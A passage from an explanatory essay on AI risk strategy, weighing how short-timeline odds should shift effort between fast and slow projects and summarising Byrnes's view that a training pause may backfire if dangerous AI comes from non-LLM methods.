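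At Ord's odds of one in five that AI comes within five years, work that helps only in that case has to do more than four times as much good, when it does help, as work that helps only if AI comes later. The reader gave even odds of AI fully automating AI research within five years, and at even odds the first kind of work only has to do more good than the second. Someone who is sure that language models will fail should use lower odds than either, and so should lean further towards slow projects. Step 1 therefore supports a shift towards slow projects, but it doesn't support doing nothing.

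Step 1 also affects which measures would help. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that such a pause is probably good if language models lead to transformative AI, but probably counterproductive if the danger lies with a very different method. Researchers who can't scale would put more effort into new algorithms, which he considers the real bottleneck, so dangerous AI could arrive sooner. He would rather that they stopped publishing the relevant ideas, though he admits that asking them to stop won't gain much time.
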